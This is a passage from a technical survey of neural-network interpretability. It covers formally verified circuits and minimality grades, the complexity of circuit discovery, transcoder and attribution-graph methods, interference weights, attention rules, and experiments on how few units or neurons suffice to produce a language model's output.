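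Suppose a neuron's total is 2x₁ + x₃ and the given input is (1, 1, 3). The total is 5, so the neuron is on, and the solver can treat its output as equal to its total. This simplification is wrong for inputs that turn the neuron off, so the final explanation must include the condition 2x₁ + x₃ > 0. Kolárik and colleagues prove that the explanation is correct for the original network when such conditions are added.

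In a milder version, the solver tries the given input's states first but can still consider the others. A third version compares the input with an adversarially altered copy and fixes only the neurons that have the same state for both. These methods produced explanations for networks with up to 14 hidden layers. Fixing every neuron was fastest on the medical data and traffic signs. On deeper networks for digits and photographs, it often ran out of time, and the third version did better.

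In heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every explanation from the milder version fell within the corresponding one from fixing all neurons, although the extra conditions might be expected to make explanations narrower. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the solver's proof is easier to generalise when the problem is simpler. But the resulting formulas can take up megabytes. Unlike Gopinath and colleagues, who drop neuron states to shorten the explanation, Kolárik and colleagues keep them to make the proof faster.

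### Circuits with guarantees

The patterns so far describe neurons in the unmodified network. A circuit has to reproduce the network's behaviour when the other parts are patched, meaning that their values are replaced, commonly with zero or the average over a dataset. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may fail on other inputs or with other substitute values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to rule out both kinds of failure.

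In the following conditions, G is the full network, C is the circuit, r is the list of substitute values for everything outside it, and δ is the largest difference in output that the researcher accepts:

- **Input-robust:** for every input z in a region, |C(z, r) − G(z)| ≤ δ, with r fixed.
- **Patching-robust:** for every r that some input in a region produces, |C(x, r) − G(x)| ≤ δ, for each given input x.

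Patching robustness is closer to a sufficient activator, since the guarantee must hold when everything outside the set changes. But the parts outside the set take only reachable values, and the circuit runs on particular inputs, so the guarantee is local.

A verifier normally checks one network, but both conditions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. They call this a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier checks that their outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit runs on x, while the full network runs on any z in the region and supplies the values for the parts outside the circuit. A further extension checks both conditions at once.

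### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two inputs that are 0 or 1. Its six parts compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

where ⊕ is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The network combines all six with XOR. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is sufficient if its parts also give x₂ for every input.

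| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | all six parts: v₁ is essential, v₆ is not |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | no sufficient circuit has fewer parts | {v₁} |

The second example is not subset-minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel, so both can be removed together but neither can be removed alone. Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with the first five parts, but that circuit is also locally minimal, so the full set better shows the difference between the two properties. For activators, "cardinally minimal" means the same as "smallest".

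For a single neuron, local and subset minimality coincide, because adding requirements to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. Circuits can lack this property, called monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x from 0 to 1, with three hidden units and zero as the substitute value. The last unit alone gives the right answer. Adding the first ReLU unit gives 2x, so adding a part has destroyed sufficiency. Greedy removal starts with all three units, finds that it cannot remove any one of them, and stops, although it could have removed the two ReLU units together.

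Using reachable values instead of zero does not solve this. The two ReLU units always have the same value z, so they cancel and the last unit is still sufficient alone. Adding the first ReLU unit to the circuit makes the output 2x − z, which is wrong unless z equals x.

Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the test requires both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and values from different inputs can be mixed freely without leaving the reachable set. The last condition is demanding, and it fails in the ReLU example because one ReLU unit can never be 1 while the other is 0. If such mixtures were possible, the last unit would no longer be sufficient alone, and greedy removal would correctly keep all three. The condition also fails in the hidden layer of the running example, whose neurons reach their extremes at different inputs. The proof of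 subset-minimality therefore applies when the parts can vary independently.

### Algorithms and results

The algorithms differ in how many verifier calls they need. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 10 calls for 1,000 parts. One greedy pass needs 1,000 calls and gives a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic. Repeating the pass until nothing changes always gives a locally minimal circuit, but can take about 500,000 calls.

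A fourth algorithm searches for the smallest circuit, using the duality between sufficient sets and blocking sets. It tests small groups of parts to find the blocking sets, which are the groups that break the network, then finds the smallest set that contains at least one part from each. If the test is monotonic, no sufficient circuit can be smaller than this set, so if the set is itself sufficient, it is the smallest circuit. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for larger blocking sets and repeats the process.

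Hadad and colleagues tested greedy removal on image networks, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The parts were neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. For each network, they compared 100 circuits found by testing sampled inputs with 100 found by verifying a whole region around those inputs:

| Images | Parts kept, sampled | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Parts kept, verified | Average time, verified |
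|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits necessarily held throughout the region, since the search removed a part only when the verifier confirmed that the circuit would still hold. More importantly, most sampled circuits failed, although making them reliable took only one to three more parts on average. Sampling took less than a second per circuit.

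The results for patching were similar. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zero as the substitute value stayed accurate for all reachable substitutes, as did between 33% and 63% of those found with averages. Verified circuits were about the same size, except for digits, where they had 17 parts instead of 20. In some runs, the circuits found by greedy removal matched the lower bound on size from blocking sets, which proves that they were as small as possible.

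These networks are small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantees also depend on the chosen region and on δ. Still, the experiments give good reason to doubt a circuit that has been tested only on samples, even for inputs very close to those samples.

### What worst-case hardness means in practice

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard it is to find small circuits in multilayer perceptrons when the neurons outside the circuit are set to zero. A local sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output for one known input, and a global one does so for every input.

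| Task | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | polynomial time | open |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Checking a proposed local circuit is easy, since it takes one run of the circuit and one of the network. Choosing among the possible sets of neurons is the difficult part. In the global case, each candidate must also work for every input, so checking each one requires its own search over inputs.

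The problem remains hard in general even for networks with few layers. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size, under any of the five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues consider. All these results assume standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

The results rule out an efficient method that works for every network, but training might still give particular networks a structure that makes small circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far counts against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. That evidence is indirect, since these failures could also be due to flaws in the methods.

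Because the local problem is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into a logic problem and use solvers that often work well despite the hard worst case. They can also look for quasi-minimal circuits, which may include many unnecessary parts. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular method is well suited to finding these circuits. It goes through the components one at a time and removes each one that has little effect on behaviour. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can always find a subset-minimal local circuit of any size.

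## Sufficient neurons and weight-only explanations in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains a hidden layer of neurons, processes each token's list separately.

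### Where the worst-case test breaks down

The test for a sufficient activator needs a neuron with a known set of parents, fixed weights and limited outputs. In a transformer, the set of parents is very large because each layer adds to a running total, so a neuron's input depends on all the earlier layers. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) counts about five million connections for a text of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, even though it treats each MLP as a single connection per token. In the earlier estimate, the smallest activator already had over a thousand members with 4,096 parents.

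Many of these models have gated neurons, which cause another difficulty because they multiply two sums. A parent that raises one sum raises the neuron's output if the other sum is positive and lowers it if the other sum is negative. The parent's worst value therefore depends on the other parents, so the analyst can't choose each parent's worst value separately.

Most transformers also normalise each list before using it, dividing every number by the list's root mean square. The list (1, 1) stays the same, but (1, 7) becomes (0.2, 1.4). The first number therefore has only a fifth of the effect in the second list that it has in the first, although it starts as 1 in both and its weight is the same.

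Normalisation limits the inputs, but far too loosely to give useful thresholds. After the division and before any learned rescaling, a vector of 4,096 numbers has a length of at most 64. If a neuron's weights have a standard deviation of 1/64, its weighted sum must lie between about −64 and 64, and a gated neuron's output can't exceed about 4,096.

Attention is the biggest departure from the networks discussed so far. An attention head calculates a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

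share of token i = exp(scoreᵢ) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The head then mixes information from the tokens in these proportions, so the strength of the connection between two tokens depends on the whole text. Suppose exp(score) is 8 for one important word and 1 for every other word. The important word gets half of the attention if there are eight other words, but less than 1% if there are 1,000. A rule about the important word can therefore guarantee very little unless it also restricts the rest of the text.

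### Connection strengths from the weights

Researchers can learn something from a transformer's weights without running any text through the model. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) first replace each MLP with a transcoder, a wider ReLU layer trained to give nearly the same output with only a few units active at a time. These units, called features, tend to respond to a single concept, while the original neurons often respond to several.

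Each feature has an encoder vector, which contains its incoming weights, and a decoder vector, which contains its outgoing ones. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is

activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The activation depends on the input, but the product of the two vectors does not. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the model's representation of each token also shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to respond mainly to Polish surnames.

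Dunefsky and colleagues motivate their method with a similar case. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature. This doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature could stay off while the Polish feature is on. If it could, the Polish feature wouldn't be sufficient, and the fixed product can't rule this out. For example, if the connection has a strength of 2 and the later feature has a bias of −1, the Polish feature at 1 turns the later feature on. But another feature at 1 with a connection of −3 would turn it off again. Contributions through attention heads are even less predictable because they also depend on the attention shares.

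*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025, Anthropic) extended this approach to features that contribute to several later layers at once, and used them to replace all of a model's MLPs. The best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

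Because of this gap, they mostly study one prompt at a time. They correct the replacement's errors for that prompt and freeze the attention shares and normalisation at their values on it. Each feature's total is then a simple sum of contributions, which they draw as an attribution graph. Freezing removes two of the obstacles, but the explanation covers only that prompt.

It also leaves out why the model attends to particular words. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG", and the graph traces each of these letters back to the word it comes from. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

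The replacement model also has global weights, which are the same for every prompt. They are the products of decoder and encoder vectors described above, added up over the layers in between. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promotes answers ending in 5.

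They also explain why the model needs such intermediate features, with an argument that holds for any weights. Suppose each of the two numbers in a problem contributes separately to a feature's total. Then the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both positive, at least one of the others must be positive too. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step without also responding to a wrong sum. This guarantee is input-independent, but it limits what a feature can do rather than establishing what is enough to activate it.

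### Interference between features

Outside narrow tasks such as addition, many global weights are misleading. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game, many led to features with no clear relation to games. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) attributes such connections to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

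Suppose a model has to compress three features into two numbers. It can represent them as unit vectors 120° apart. Each vector then has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so unrelated features have negative weights between them. These weights do no harm if only one feature is active at a time, because a ReLU turns the unwanted −0.5 into 0. But in the worst case, where all three features are at 1, each output is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the signal disappears.

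The problem grows with the number of features. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. If the directions were random, the negative weights at each feature would add up to about −9, compared with a weight of 1 for the intended connection. A test with free values would find no sufficient activator. Yet each feature is active only 2% of the time, so about two are active at once and the worst case almost never happens. Olah and colleagues think interference may be the main barrier to analysing whole models instead of single prompts.

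One way to filter out interference is to weight each connection by how often its two features are active together:

adjusted weight = global weight × average(source × target) / average(target)

Here "source" and "target" are the activations of the two features. Ameisen and colleagues found that this adjustment brought more meaningful connections to the top, but the result depends on the texts used for the averages, so it no longer follows from the weights alone. They also note that the adjustment handles inhibition badly, because if one feature always turns another off, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero. A sufficient activator, however, must account for everything that could turn the neuron off.

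*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured the effect of these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million weights. When the model is completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections outweigh it, and the model correctly predicts "E".

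They then estimated each weight's effect on the output over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect increased the model's prediction error by only 0.01, from about 3.3. Removing 85% increased it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights. These increases are averages, so errors on rare texts could still be large. As in the earlier pruning example, a guarantee for the pruned model does not necessarily hold for the original.

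### Rules for attention

Attribution graphs take the attention shares as given. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to explain them with rules. They study features in the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads, which they found with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal values as combinations of a few features. They describe three kinds of rule:

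- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one word follows another at any distance. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses the feature when a particular word is present, such as "Montreal" before "speaks".
- A counting rule depends on how often a word occurs. One feature tends to respond more strongly when "games" appears several times.

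The method ranks pairs of words or features by connection strength, or by their estimated effect on a small set of texts. About 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, though the rules are less accurate in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all. It left out weak activations, where a rule is more likely to be wrong.

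Absence rules show why a skip-gram alone is not sufficient. One feature responds to "://" followed by "com", as in a web address, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. Suppose exp(score) is 8 for "://", 1 for each of eight other tokens, and 16 for "twitter". Adding "twitter" reduces the attention on "://" from a half to a quarter, and "twitter" itself gets half. If "://" promotes the feature and "twitter" suppresses it, each with a strength of 1, the total falls from 0.5 to −0.25.

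Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram also contained a word or feature that worked against it in this way. When Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of such a word to the start of a text, the activation fell further with each copy. They also point out that an attention score adds up contributions from many pairs of features, while each rule covers only one pair. The rules are therefore useful heuristics, but they don't guarantee that a feature is active.

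### Searching for sufficient units with WASD

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, look for sufficient sets of units by experiment. They argue that a high attribution score does not show that a unit is either necessary or sufficient, and that attribution graphs are dense and change too much when the prompt changes slightly. Their method produces a short list of units with a value for each. The list counts as sufficient if clamping the units to these values preserves the model's next token in at least 90% of versions of the prompt with some tokens missing or replaced. Anchors use the same precision test, but with fixed words instead of clamped units.

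The search has four steps:

1. Apply Anthropic's circuit-tracing method to each altered prompt, and record every unit's activation and its contribution to the output.
2. Set each unit's clamp value to 6.5 times its highest recorded activation.
3. Go through the units from the highest average contribution to the lowest, keeping each one that increases precision, until precision reaches 90%.
4. Try removing each unit from the list, and leave it out if precision stays at 90% or more.

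Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this search may not find the smallest set. It can also miss a set completely if two units work only in combination, like the parents of an "and" neuron, because neither increases precision alone and the search discards both.

They tested WASD on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, with 1,820 sentences from SST-2, a dataset for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 2,191 factual statements to complete from CounterFact. For comparison, they clamped the units with the highest attribution scores, using a separately tuned multiplier for each number of units:

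| Units clamped | Precision, SST-2 | Precision, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| WASD (average of 1.5 units on SST-2, 2.8 on CounterFact) | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| Top 3 by attribution | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Top 5 by attribution | 40.9% | 48.7% |
| Top 10 by attribution | 31.0% | 50.3% |

The tuned multipliers make it less likely that WASD did better only by using larger values, so the choice of units seems to matter. But WASD tests its choices on altered prompts and continues until precision reaches 90%, so a result just above 90% is largely built into the method. The small number of units is more informative. The comparison also lacks a baseline with nothing clamped, which would show how often the altered prompts give the same output anyway.

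To test stability, Yu and colleagues added neutral openings such as "Note that," and measured how much the chosen set changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). WASD scored 0.048 on SST-2 and 0.103 on CounterFact. The top ten units by attribution were almost as stable on SST-2, at 0.052, but much less stable on CounterFact, at 0.260. The extra testing took about 44 seconds per explanation on eight GPUs, in addition to 38 seconds for the attribution graph.

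They also used WASD to control the model's output language. They found units that kept the output in Chinese for four Chinese prompts, then clamped these units while the model completed English statements. The output was in Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for prompting and 14.8% for units chosen by attribution. It was also more fluent than with either alternative, as measured with a second language model. Its meaning was slightly closer to the English statement than with prompting, but the margins of error overlap.

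### Forcing an output and explaining it

WASD's results show that clamping a few units can often force an output, but not that these units normally produce it. The clamp value is 6.5 times the highest activation on any of the altered prompts, so an active unit never reaches it on those prompts without intervention. The condition of a WASD rule was therefore not met when the model produced the original output, so the rule does not explain that output.

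A very large value can make a neuron sufficient for a result that the network never produces, as the example network shows. For permitted inputs, the highest output of N1,0 is 0.774. Clamping N1,0 to 6.5 times this value, about 5.03, adds 8.15 to the total at N2,0, and the other two parents can subtract at most 1.19. N2,0 then outputs at least 0.999 for every input, although it is never active in the unmodified network.

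Yu and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that too high a multiplier would turn the method into "an analysis of a single neuron's preferred output". They chose 6.5 by testing which values balanced precision and size well. But the rules on SST-2 average only 1.5 units, so many must contain just one, and the concern still applies. Repeating the test with values that the units reach naturally would help show whether the units explain the output. Unusual values matter less for controlling a model, as long as the text remains coherent.

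The guarantee also covers only prompts similar to the original, and it is estimated from a sample. Even if 50 out of 50 sampled prompts kept the same output, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 94%. In Beckers's terms, WASD tests a probabilistic form of weak sufficiency, not the direct sufficiency of an activator, because unclamped units respond normally to each prompt.

The units that Yu and colleagues call neurons come from the replacement model used for circuit tracing. One such unit may represent the combined effect of many of Gemma's own neurons, so the low counts do not show how many of Gemma's neurons would be enough.

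### How few of a model's own neurons are enough

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons. The task was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The score was the model's preference for the correct form ("have") over the incorrect one ("has").

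They ranked neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then kept only the highest-ranked ones. They set every other MLP neuron to its average activation over a dataset and measured

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with all neurons averaged) / (score of the full model − score with all neurons averaged)

A faithfulness of 1 means the chosen neurons fully preserve the model's preference. For example, if the full model scores 4, averaging every neuron gives 0.5, and the circuit scores 3.8, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or about 0.94. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging the chosen neurons and leaving the rest alone. If the same calculation then gives a value close to 0, the model's preference depends on the chosen neurons.

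About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures when tested on 40 new pairs for each sentence type. In this case, ranking neurons by influence found a small set that was sufficient in practice. Much of the improvement came from measuring neurons directly instead of the MLP's final output, which required circuits about 100 times larger. The same advantage appeared in two Gemma 2 models. In a version of the test without paired sentences, setting the other neurons to zero instead of to their averages gave the same overall pattern.

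The result is still much weaker than a guarantee. Faithfulness is an average, so errors on different sentences can cancel out, and preserving a preference between two verb forms does not preserve the whole output. The attention heads also continue to work normally, so the 200 neurons are not enough by themselves. The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two tokens as two neurons. When Arora and colleagues removed connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to hold faithfulness above 80%.

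They also traced how a conversational version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for this question had 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. They had already excluded 12 neurons that were active in every dataset, because these revealed nothing specific to the task. The model may still need those 12, so the remaining neurons are better understood as the informative part of a sufficient set.

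Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of a single neuron in this model by factors from 0 to 2, a much smaller change than WASD's. For most of their 50 questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron is therefore influential under fairly normal conditions, but the experiment does not show that it is sufficient for the correct answer.

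Kervadec and colleagues set a harder test by trying to reproduce the probabilities of all possible next tokens. They analysed ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on several thousand sentences from Wikipedia. For each sentence, they worked backwards from the final output, repeatedly adding the connection that carried the largest share of the input to a component already included. They set all other connections to zero.

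About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, the method recovered 40% to 60% of the total probability, and recovering more required about ten times as many connections. In a model with five million connections for a given text, 0.1% is still about 5,000. These sets may be larger than necessary, since the search uses only the size of each contribution. The number needed varied with the input and was higher for rarer words and less certain predictions.
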